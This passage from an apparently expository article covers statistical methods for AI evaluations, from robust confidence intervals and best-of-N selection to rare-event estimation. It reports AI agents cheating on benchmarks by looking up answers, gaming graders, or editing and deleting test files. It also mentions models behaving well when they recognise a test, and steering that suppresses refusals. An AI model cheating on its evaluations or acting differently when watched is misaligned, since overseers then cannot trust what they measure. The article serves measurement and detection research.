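This reassurance no longer holds if someone can choose which outputs to replace. With up to 50 replacements, the clean sample could have contained 50 violations, so the interval runs from 0 to 6.5%. If almost half the outputs could have been replaced, the true violation rate could also be close to one half.

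The 1.5% therefore holds only if contamination was unrelated to what the clean output would have been. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test probably violates that condition, because it may recognise exactly the prompts where it would otherwise have broken the rule.

### Scores with several dimensions or shared noise

Some evaluations estimate many averages at once, such as the average embedding of a model's replies. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends the result for bell curves to d dimensions. The smallest possible confidence region has a diameter of order 1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)). Computing it requires checking every direction in the space, which isn't feasible for large d. A faster algorithm adds an error of order 1/√m and needs a number of samples and steps that grows like d raised to a multiple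 of m. Halving this added error quadruples m, which raises the sample size to about its fourth power. The paper gives evidence that a broad class of algorithms can't do substantially better. Fast algorithms can still estimate the mean itself with the best possible order of error, without knowing ε.

Error bars improve when the contamination is more restricted. In Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, contaminated items may have any underlying value, but the measurement noise follows the same bell-shaped distribution for every item. The paper lists crowd-sourced evaluation of language models as one application. For example, some replies sent to human raters might come from the wrong model, while the raters' errors follow the same distribution for all replies. For each candidate mean, the method subtracts the clean part from the data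 and checks whether the remainder could be values with that noise added.

If the noise level σ is known, the shortest adaptive interval for clean data then has a length of order σ/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The interval shrinks much faster than at a logarithmic rate, but more slowly than at the usual rate, where halving takes four times as much data. If σ is unknown, the length is at least of order σ/n^(1/8), and halving that takes 256 times as much data. An evaluator has to choose between the two contamination models beforehand because, as Wang and colleagues prove, no interval that is valid for arbitrary contamination can also achieve the shorter length when the noise is shared.

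In one regression problem, error bars can be almost as short when ε is unknown as when it is known. Xie and colleagues estimate how a score depends on measured features, such as prompt length, when a share ε of the scores contains an arbitrary extra error. Their interval has a length of order 1/((1 − ε)√n), which is the best possible even when ε is known. At ε = 50% it is about twice as long as for clean data, and it still shrinks as the sample grows. The result requires the extra errors to be unrelated to the features, so that they don't create a false trend. A grader who adds arbitrary bonuses to some scores, regardless of the prompt, meets this condition. A crash that sets the score to zero violates it, because the error is then minus the score the run would have received, which depends on the features.

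An unknown contaminated share can be a much bigger problem in network data. Suppose an evaluator lets 200 agents interact in pairs and records whether each pair colludes, and one bad agent can corrupt the results for all of its pairs. Cho and colleagues prove that no interval for the collusion rate p can adapt to an unknown share of bad agents, except possibly when p is extremely close to 0 or 100%. With N agents, the best length is of order √(p(1 − p)/N) + 1/N, however clean the data are. This is because a network with two hidden communities can look just like a uniform one with a slightly different rate.

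### Prediction intervals for a single output

An evaluator may also want to predict one new result, such as the cost of the next task, instead of an average. *Split conformal prediction* does this with very few assumptions. The evaluator fits a predictor on one set of tasks, measures its errors on a second set (the calibration set), and takes roughly the 90th percentile of those errors. The prediction plus or minus that amount contains the next result at least 90% of the time, provided the next task is comparable to those in the calibration set.

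Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination*, study what happens when either set contains a mixture. Suppose 5% of the calibration tasks are contaminated. If the contaminated tasks all have tiny errors, the 90th percentile of all the calibration errors is only the 89.5th percentile of the clean errors, because (0.90 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.895. If they all have huge errors, it is the 94.7th percentile, because 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. In the second case, the intervals are longer than necessary but still contain the next result often enough.

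The loss of coverage is therefore small and easy to correct. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier correction that multiplies the permitted miss rate by one minus the contamination share. Aiming for a miss rate of 9.5% instead of 10% restores 90% coverage here. Interval length is the greater problem, because huge errors among the contaminated tasks can make the interval arbitrarily long if the contamination share reaches the permitted miss rate. The bounds on length require a smaller share, so they don't cover a 95% prediction interval with 5% contamination. Contamination in the first set distorts the predictor itself. For algorithms whose predictor changes little when a few training tasks change, the effect on the interval is at most proportional to the contaminated share. Collecting more data does not reduce either effect.

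The small correction works only for mixtures. If someone removes the 5% of calibration tasks with the largest errors and substitutes tasks with tiny errors, the 90th percentile of the edited data is the 85th percentile of the clean errors. The evaluator would have to aim for 95% coverage to get 90%.

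## Outputs selected by a known rule

The intervals in the last section are wide because the evaluator doesn't know how the unrepresentative outputs got into the sample. An evaluator who knows the selection rule can often correct for it. Suppose a developer publishes all 30 violations from the running example but only one in ten of the other 970 responses, picked at random. Violations then make up 30 of 127 published responses, or 24%. Counting each of the other 97 responses ten times gives 30 in 1,000, the original 3%.

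If the rule keeps output x with a known probability a(x), the evaluator weights each kept output by 1/a(x). This works only if a(x) is above zero for every kind of output. If the developer never publishes refusals, for example, weighting the published outputs can't account for them. If the developer doesn't disclose the rule, the evaluator has to use worst-case bounds.

### The best of N attempts

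A common selection rule is to let a model try each task N times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Let p be the success rate of a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the reported success rate is

s = 1 − (1 − p)^N, and therefore p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/N)

With N = 10 and a reported rate of 50%, p is 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or 6.7%. The same formula converts error bars. If the model solved 50 of 100 tasks, Wilson's interval for s runs from 40.4% to 59.6%, which corresponds to 5.0% to 8.7% for p. The interval would have been 5.3% to 8.4% if the evaluator had seen all 1,000 single attempts, with 67 successes, so selection loses very little precision.

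If the developer doesn't disclose N, a reported rate of 50% is compatible with very different models:

| Attempts per task (N) | Success rate of a single attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% |

If N may also vary between tasks, any rate above zero and up to 50% fits. The rate can't exceed 50% because the best of several attempts succeeds at least as often as one attempt. An upper limit on N gives a lower limit on p, so an evaluator who knows only that N was at most 10 can conclude that p is at least 6.7%.

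The formula also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If the model always solves half of them and never solves the other half, the best of ten and a single attempt both succeed 50% of the time. When task difficulty is unknown, a 50% best-of-ten rate could therefore reflect an average single-attempt rate anywhere from 6.7% to 50%. Publishing the number of successes for each task, instead of only whether there was one, would resolve this ambiguity.

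### Choosing among model variants

Companies can also select whole models. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests, converts the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the contests between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

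Picking the variant with the highest score gives an inflated score even if all the variants are identical, because the winner is usually one that was lucky with its votes. On average, the best of 10 identical variants scores 1.5 standard errors too high, and the best of 27 about 2.0. To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

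The platform, now called Arena, replied that the gap between the identical entries is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but publishing only the higher score still biases the result upward. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the higher of the two is about 6 points too high on average.

The size of the effect is also disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena replies that the gain in such a simulation depends entirely on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. Its own simulation of identical variants gives a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a gain of the same order, about 14 points, because 3,000 votes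 leave a standard error of about 6 points and the highest of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the platform, separates luck from real differences between variants and argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for the true scores of 27 variants and 6 points for voting noise. The highest observed score is about 42 points above the variants' average. Roughly 38 of those points reflect how much better the chosen variant is than the average variant, and 3 or 4 are luck. If the variants were identical, luck alone would put the highest score 12 points above the average.

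Whether the 38 points count as bias depends on the quantity being estimated. They are a real advantage of the released model for someone choosing a chatbot, but they bias a comparison of how well two companies build models if one company entered 27 variants and the other entered one. More votes won't remove that bias. Correcting for it requires the number of variants and preferably all their scores, so Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time.

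Further votes remove the luck, but only gradually if the score pools old and new votes. In its reply, Arena said that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it planned to call the score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. If those were pooled with 3,000 earlier votes, about 7 of the 11 points would remain. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena still allows several private variants per company, reports their results only to that company, and marks scores as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes have arrived.

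The Llama 4 case involved more than selection. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta tested 27 variants and then took second place with the one model it made public. But the programmer Simon Willison (2025) records on his blog that in April 2025 Arena described the Llama 4 entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and added the downloadable version as a separate entry. Correcting the customized model's score for N would not give the downloadable model's score. Arena first responded to the paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. This disappointed Willison, because a company can follow that rule and still benefit from selection by releasing its highest-scoring variant.

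### Weighting by probability

The same website also shows new and leading models more often than others. Because this selection rule is known, its effect can be undone, and Arena says that it reweights the votes so that the sampling rates don't bias the scores. *Importance sampling* relies on this kind of reweighting. An evaluator deliberately samples from a distribution other than the target and corrects for the difference.

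Let p(x) be the probability of output x under the target distribution and q(x) its probability under the distribution that the evaluator samples from. Let h(x) be 1 if x breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The target rate is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over outputs drawn from q. To estimate this average, the evaluator samples from q, weights each output by w(x) = p(x)/q(x), sums the weights of the violations and divides by the number of samples.

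For example, suppose role-play prompts make up 10% of ordinary use and lead to violations 21% of the time, while other prompts do so 1% of the time. The evaluator draws half of 1,000 prompts from each group. If the counts come out as expected, the results are:

| Prompts | Ordinary use | Evaluation | Weight | Violations | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 105 | 21 |
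| All others | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 110 | 30 |

The raw rate of 11% is far too high, but the weighted rate is 3%, as in the running example. The weighted rate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for 1,000 prompts from ordinary use, because the evaluator took more samples where violations are common.

### Sampling from a less safe model

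This gain is much larger for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a request once in 10,000 times. In 500 ordinary samples, the evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply. Suppose an altered version of the model gives the same harmful replies 10% of the time, each with 1,000 times its original probability. Of 500 samples from the altered version, about 50 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 13% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need over 500,000 replies for the same precision.

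Angell and colleagues, who made the estimates of one-in-10,000 risks described earlier, create such versions by *activation steering*. They compare a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction that separates the two, and partly remove it, which makes refusals less likely. Removing more of it produces more harmful replies, but those replies are less like the original model's. The researchers therefore blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They use 10% of the requests to choose the settings. The ideal sampler would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original model produces them. Every weight would then equal the rate being estimated, but building this sampler would require already knowing that rate.

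The main test compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, for the 313 harmful requests and five models described earlier. The estimates mostly agreed, and the paper reports that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. The method also worked on two of the models for 20 leading questions designed to elicit flattery and 20 designed to elicit made-up facts. It helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

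The evidence is weakest for the rarest replies. If harmful replies occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the reference of 10,000 ordinary samples contains one on average. One harmful reply in 10,000 samples is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so agreement with such a reference is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. The comparison for harmful requests also excluded requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 samples.

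Angell and colleagues then used the method to study how wording affects risk. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target models. For one request, the estimated risk for the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewrite. We can therefore infer little about a request in general from an estimate for one wording.

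Risk estimates for many wordings can be used to predict the chance that at least one of n new requests has a risk above some threshold. If a share g of requests is above the threshold, that chance is 1 − (1 − g)^n, the same formula as for the best of N attempts. Estimates for 30% of the rewrites predicted this chance well for the other 70%. However, the split was random, so rewrites of the same request could be in both groups, and entirely new requests would be a harder test.

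### Probabilities too small to sample

Angell and colleagues hold the request fixed and let the reply vary. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead choose the input at random and have the model always pick its most likely token. They try to estimate how often a random input leads to a given output when that happens too rarely to observe by sampling, a task they call *low probability estimation*.

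The experiments used three small models and eight artificial input distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters or of Spanish word pieces. The target outputs were single tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The reference probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most targets even once.

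Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the target token more likely, sample more of those, and use weights to correct for the oversampling. Two others use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding any such input. The better of these splits the model's final internal state into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines the parts from n samples into n² artificial states. It then counts how many would produce the target token. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and all the methods beat ordinary sampling, though one did so only barely.

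Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching can fail completely. In their example, a model computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating hashes as random. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the problem as open. It matters to the institute because an AI system working against its supervisors might misbehave only in the rare cases that they would miss.

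In the same setting, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that input searches often find nothing for the rarest targets and so estimate their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. The newer paper's method moves towards the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage. If one case in ten passes at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. The method samples internal states from a fitted distribution, so any error in the fit carries over into the estimate. Which method is best depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation tends to overestimate rare risks, which is an advantage if underestimates are much more dangerous.

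Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) return to fixed requests and random replies in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train the altered model instead of steering it, and don't need examples of the rare event to start. They tested over 300 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on two models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in 10 million in their simplest test, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. But with 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error was still a factor of about 16 on average.

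*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different method, which changes existing replies step by step toward the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original, unaltered model and periodically shift effort to unfinished replies whose internal activations suggest that the rare event is more likely.

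### How weighted estimates fail

A weighted estimate can't include outputs that the sampler never produces. Suppose a model breaks a rule in two ways, at rates of 2% and 1%, and the evaluator samples from an altered version that breaks it only in the first way. The estimate will settle at 2% however many samples the evaluator takes. Blending in the original model's token probabilities gives every possible output some chance of appearing, but that chance may be far too small to matter.

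Suppose the harmful replies in the one-in-10,000 example come in two equally likely kinds, A and B. The altered version produces A in 10% of replies and B in one of every 100,000. Each A has a weight of 0.0005 and each B a weight of 5. In 99.5% of samples of 500, no B appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the rest, a single B raises the estimate to about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average even though none is close to the true rate.

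When no B appears, the usual warning signs are also missing. All the harmful replies have the same weight, so the standard error looks small. Yang and colleagues monitor the *effective sample size*, which falls when a few weights dominate, but it is calculated only from the weights that have appeared. The estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 could therefore mean that harmful replies are extremely rare with that wording, or that the altered model missed the usual route to them.

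Long replies make this worse because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% on each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight differs from 1 by a factor of more than 17,000.

Weighting can also increase the error from contaminated outputs. In a weighted sample of n outputs, a planted violation with weight w adds w/n to the estimated rate instead of 1/n. In the role-play example, 50 planted violations could raise the estimate by 9 percentage points if they were all replies to other prompts, compared with 5 points in an unweighted sample.

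When a behaviour is rare, a single labelling mistake can distort the estimate. In the example with 500 samples from the altered model, harmless replies have an average weight of about 1.1, while harmful ones have a weight of 0.001. If the labelling software flags one harmless reply of average weight as harmful, the estimate rises by 1.1/500, or 0.22 percentage points, which is 22 times the true rate. One false alarm among 10,000 ordinary samples would only double the estimate. Evaluators should therefore manually check the flagged replies with the largest weights.

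### Why red-team results are not rates

*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Suppose testers write 200 prompts and 60 of them lead to violations. The resulting 30% is these testers' success rate against the model. To convert it into a rate for ordinary use, an evaluator would need to weight each prompt by its frequency in ordinary use divided by the probability that the testers would write it. Records of ordinary use might provide the frequency, but nobody knows the probability, because the testers relied on experience and intuition. The same 60 violations could come from a model that fails 10% of its users or from one that fails one user in a million. Yang and colleagues likewise note that an input that triggers a failure does not show how frequent the failure is.

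Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the required probability ratios can be computed. This is possible for an automated search that draws its prompts from a known distribution. It may also be possible to reconstruct part of a human tester's procedure. For example, if a tester sends one prompt repeatedly and stops at the first violation, on the fortieth attempt, the estimated violation rate for that prompt is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06% to 9%. If the tester reports only the violating reply, this rate can't be estimated.

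Searching for the most effective wording is another form of selection. Angell and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and sampled 100 replies to each from Llama-3.1-8B. The share of requests that received at least one harmful reply was 11% with the original wording and 61% with the worst of 25 rewrites. Reporting only the 61%, without the number of rewrites, has the same defect as reporting a best-of-N score without N.

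Red-team results can still give a lower limit on the violation rate in ordinary use if the evaluator knows how often users send a prompt that caused a violation in testing. If that prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 requests and leads to a violation 40% of the time, the overall rate is at least 0.004%. The results give no upper limit, even if the testers find nothing, because ordinary users may send prompts that no tester tried.

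## Runs in which the model cheats

An AI agent can make its own evaluation results unrepresentative by cheating. It may pass a task by finding the answer online or exploiting a fault in an automatic grader. Nobody knows what determines when an agent cheats, so the evaluator can't correct for it by weighting the runs. But the evaluator can search each run's transcript for cheating and decide how to score the runs that contain it.

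### What evaluators count as cheating

METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) counts a model as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works in practice, and solves the task in a way that invalidates the measurement (Hamin and Edelman, 2025). CAISI distinguishes "solution contamination", where the model gets hold of the answer, from "grader gaming", where it satisfies the scoring software without doing the task.

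The two definitions can differ on whether looking up a published solution is cheating when the instructions don't forbid it. According to CAISI's *Background*, only the evaluator's intent matters, so this is cheating even if the model broke no rule and had no reason to think it was doing anything wrong. Under METR's definition, whether it is cheating depends on what the task disallows.

Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating, describes a model that edits a faulty test file so that it accepts every correct answer, which could help the user. Another model deletes the test files after the tests run, which is unwelcome but doesn't affect the score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, therefore recommends that evaluators report their rule for judging exploits and whether the behaviour persists once they close the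 loophole.

### Three ways to score a flagged run

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each. The grader passes 70 runs and fails 30. Reviewers flag 30 of the passes as cheating, leaving 40 honest successes and 30 honest failures. The evaluator can treat the flagged runs in three ways:

| Flagged runs count as | Calculation | Result | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40/100 | 40% | How often the model solves a task honestly when it is able to cheat |
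| Successes | 70/100 | 70% | How often the model gets a pass by any means |
| Nothing (discarded) | 40/70 | 57% | How often the model succeeds in the runs where it doesn't cheat |

Evaluators who measure capability usually want a fourth quantity, the rate at which the model would solve these tasks if it couldn't cheat. Let g be the share of flagged runs, a the success rate in the other runs, and b the share of flagged runs that the model would have solved honestly. The target is then (1 − g)a + gb, while discarding gives a. The difference is

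a − [(1 − g)a + gb] = g(a − b)

Discarding flagged runs is therefore unbiased only if a = b, that is, only if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task. Here a is 57%. If the model could have solved only 6 of the 30 flagged tasks, b is 20%, the target is 46%, and discarding overestimates it by 11 points. If the model cheats only when it is stuck, b is zero and counting flagged runs as failures gives the right answer, 40%.

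Cheating seems to depend on the task. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of large programming tasks, measures how severe the exploitation is and finds that it grows with program size. The worst gap on this measure was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Large programs also tend to be difficult, so b is probably lower than a in such evaluations.

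CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding flagged runs when they are rare and marking them as failures when they are common. The formula supports the first half of this advice, because the error from discarding can't exceed g. If 0.3% of runs are flagged, the error is at most 0.3 points. When cheating is common, marking flagged runs as failures can be as inaccurate as discarding them, since the error is gb. But it removes the advantage a cheating model would have over one that follows the rules.

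### How flags narrow the range

If b is unknown, the honest success rate in the example lies between 40% and 70%. If the evaluator knew only that 30 of the 100 results were bad, the range for replacement contamination would apply, which is 40% to 100% (70% plus or minus 30 points). But the flagged runs are all passes, so the 30 failures are genuine and the upper end drops to 70%.

Repeating only the flagged tasks with the loophole closed can overestimate b, because it gives the model a second chance at tasks it failed to solve honestly. Suppose a model honestly solves each task with probability one half and cheats whenever it gets stuck. In 100 runs, it solves about 50 tasks honestly and cheats on the other 50. If the evaluator repeats only those 50 tasks, the model solves about 25 of them, for a total of 75%, although its true rate is 50%. To avoid this, the evaluator has to repeat all 100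 runs with the loophole closed.

Closing a loophole can also make a task harder for agents that aren't cheating. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. It now runs coding evaluations offline, but still lets agents install software and visit approved sites in cybersecurity evaluations.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. The test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* (2026).

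METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model on the same agent software. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or about the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
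| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The first figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer notes, while the last is nearly seven working weeks. Each interval accounts only for sampling error under one treatment of the cheating runs, so the standard method's interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't contain the estimate METR got by discarding those runs.

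The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates a horizon. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that it fits a logistic curve with two parameters to the results. If p is the success rate on tasks of length t, h is the horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, then

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

For example, suppose a model solves 80% of two-hour tasks without cheating, and its results on 16-hour tasks are those of the 100 runs above. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40% on the long tasks, and the curve through the two points crosses 50% at a horizon of 10 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gives 57% and a horizon of 28 hours. Counting cheating as success gives 70% and a horizon of 420 hours. A difference of 30 percentage points on the long tasks changes the horizon by a factor of 42 because a flatter curve reaches 50% only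 far beyond the longest task.

Discarding these runs works especially badly if the model cheats in every run of a long task, because no data for that task remain. This happened to METR with several long tasks that would have been particularly informative. If the model cheated in every run of the 16-hour tasks in the example, only the 80% success rate at two hours would remain, and that would be consistent with any horizon above two hours.

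According to METR's note, better results on very hard tasks can lower the estimated 80% horizon because they flatten the whole curve. Counting cheating as success can therefore raise a model's 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon.

METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

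A later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks reduce the need to extend the curve beyond the data, but the evaluator still has to decide how to score a flagged run. In one of the open-ended tasks, models design new evaluations and METR's researchers judge them, so there is no automatic grader to exploit.

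### How much cheating reviewers find

CAISI searched its past evaluations for cheating with the help of language models. As CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes, three reviewer models read each transcript along with a list of known ways to cheat and the intended solution. Each gave its suspicions a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had succeeded. Hamin and Edelman give these results as lower bounds:

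| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding published solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Finding newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfying the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Causing the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

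The averages combine models and tasks with very different rates of cheating. All the runs in the third row came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which gamed the tests on 5 of 498 tasks, or 1%. CAISI found no such cases among four other models. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, for example, every model guessed at least once at an answer without solving the puzzle, and no guess was right.

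*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks attempted it. AISI counts attempts whether or not they succeed. It used a language model to search the transcripts and regards the resulting rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI also reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and says that, as far as it knows, undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

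The security company Dreadnode found far more cheating on Cybench than CAISI had. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 puzzles of medium difficulty, once without any instruction about cheating, once with a plain prohibition, and once with a list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure. One model hardly attempted the tasks under the plain prohibition, so the researchers left out that set of runs. Without an instruction, 78 of 210 passes involved cheating, or 37%. These are the overall rates under each scoring method, with the discarded column calculated from the paper's counts:

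| Instruction | Runs with a cheating attempt | Cheating counts as failure | As graded | Flagged runs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 26.1% | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Plain prohibition | 18.6% | 36.0% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Warning of failure | 8.5% | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.6% |

The flagged runs here include failed attempts, so discarding them can give a higher rate than accepting every grade. A model that wasted its time looking for a shortcut might otherwise have solved the puzzle honestly. Without an instruction, the 132 honest solutions and 167 flagged runs are therefore compatible with an honest rate from 26% to 59%.

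The third set of runs narrows this range. If the warning changed only how often the models cheated, their honest rate was between 34.4% and 42.9%. The upper end assumes that they could have solved every puzzle on which they still cheated. Counting cheating as failure in the first set of runs therefore gave an estimate at least 8 points too low, apart from sampling error. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 38.9%, near the middle of the narrower range. That estimate may have been roughly right for these puzzles, though *SpecBench* suggests that discarding would give estimates that are too high on large programming tasks.

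The differences were larger for individual models. With no instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 15 of the 23 puzzles, passing 11 of those, and solved the other 8 honestly. Its pass rate is 35% if cheated runs count as failures, 83% if their passes count, and 100% if they are excluded. Under the plain prohibition it solved 20 puzzles honestly, or 87%, which suggests that it had often cheated on puzzles it could solve. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can change a model's total by about four puzzles. The rise from 8 to 20 is much larger than that. With the sterner warning, however, it solved only 14, so the wording may have affected more than its tendency to cheat.

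Dreadnode's 37% is higher than CAISI's 0.3% partly because the two counted cheating differently. CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, and on that basis Dreadnode's is 15%. CAISI also counted only runs that succeeded because of cheating, whereas Dreadnode counted any pass with signs of cheating, such as a search for the contest's name, even if the search didn't help. Dreadnode also tested newer models and gave them web search tools. In its first set of runs, Dreadnode didn't tell the models not to look up solutions, so the rate from that set is weak evidence of how often they break rules. The rates from the other two sets, 18.6% and 8.5%, are better evidence.

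An evaluator can't predict how often a new model will cheat from its capability. Neither AISI nor Dreadnode found a clear relationship between capability and cheating. *SpecBench* reports less exploitation by more capable models, while CAISI cites a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that found more exploitation. A rate measured on one set of tasks also may not hold on another. Kouremetis and colleagues cite earlier METR results in which models exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs on general tasks and over 30% on research engineering tasks.

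### Reviewing a random subset

Reading every transcript takes a long time (the average one in Dreadnode's audit had about 111 messages), but a random subset can still give an upper limit on the contamination share ε. Suppose reviewers who recognise every bad run read 300 randomly chosen runs and find none. The 95% upper limit on ε is then about 1%, because if 1% of runs were bad, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. If reviewers catch only 80% of bad runs, they recognise a randomly chosen run as bad with probability 0.8ε. The 1% limit then applies to 0.8ε, so the limit on ε is 1%/0.8, or 1.25%.

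Such a limit can replace an assumed value of ε. In the running example of 30 violations in 1,000 responses, assuming that up to 5% of the responses were replacements gave a range of 0 to 8%, ignoring sampling error. With a limit of 1.25%, the range is 1.75% to 4.25%. If the limit on ε and the error bar for the violation rate each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined interval has a guaranteed confidence level of only 90%. To get back to 95%, the evaluator can compute both at 97.5% confidence, which raises the limit on ε from 1% to 1.2% for perfect reviewers.

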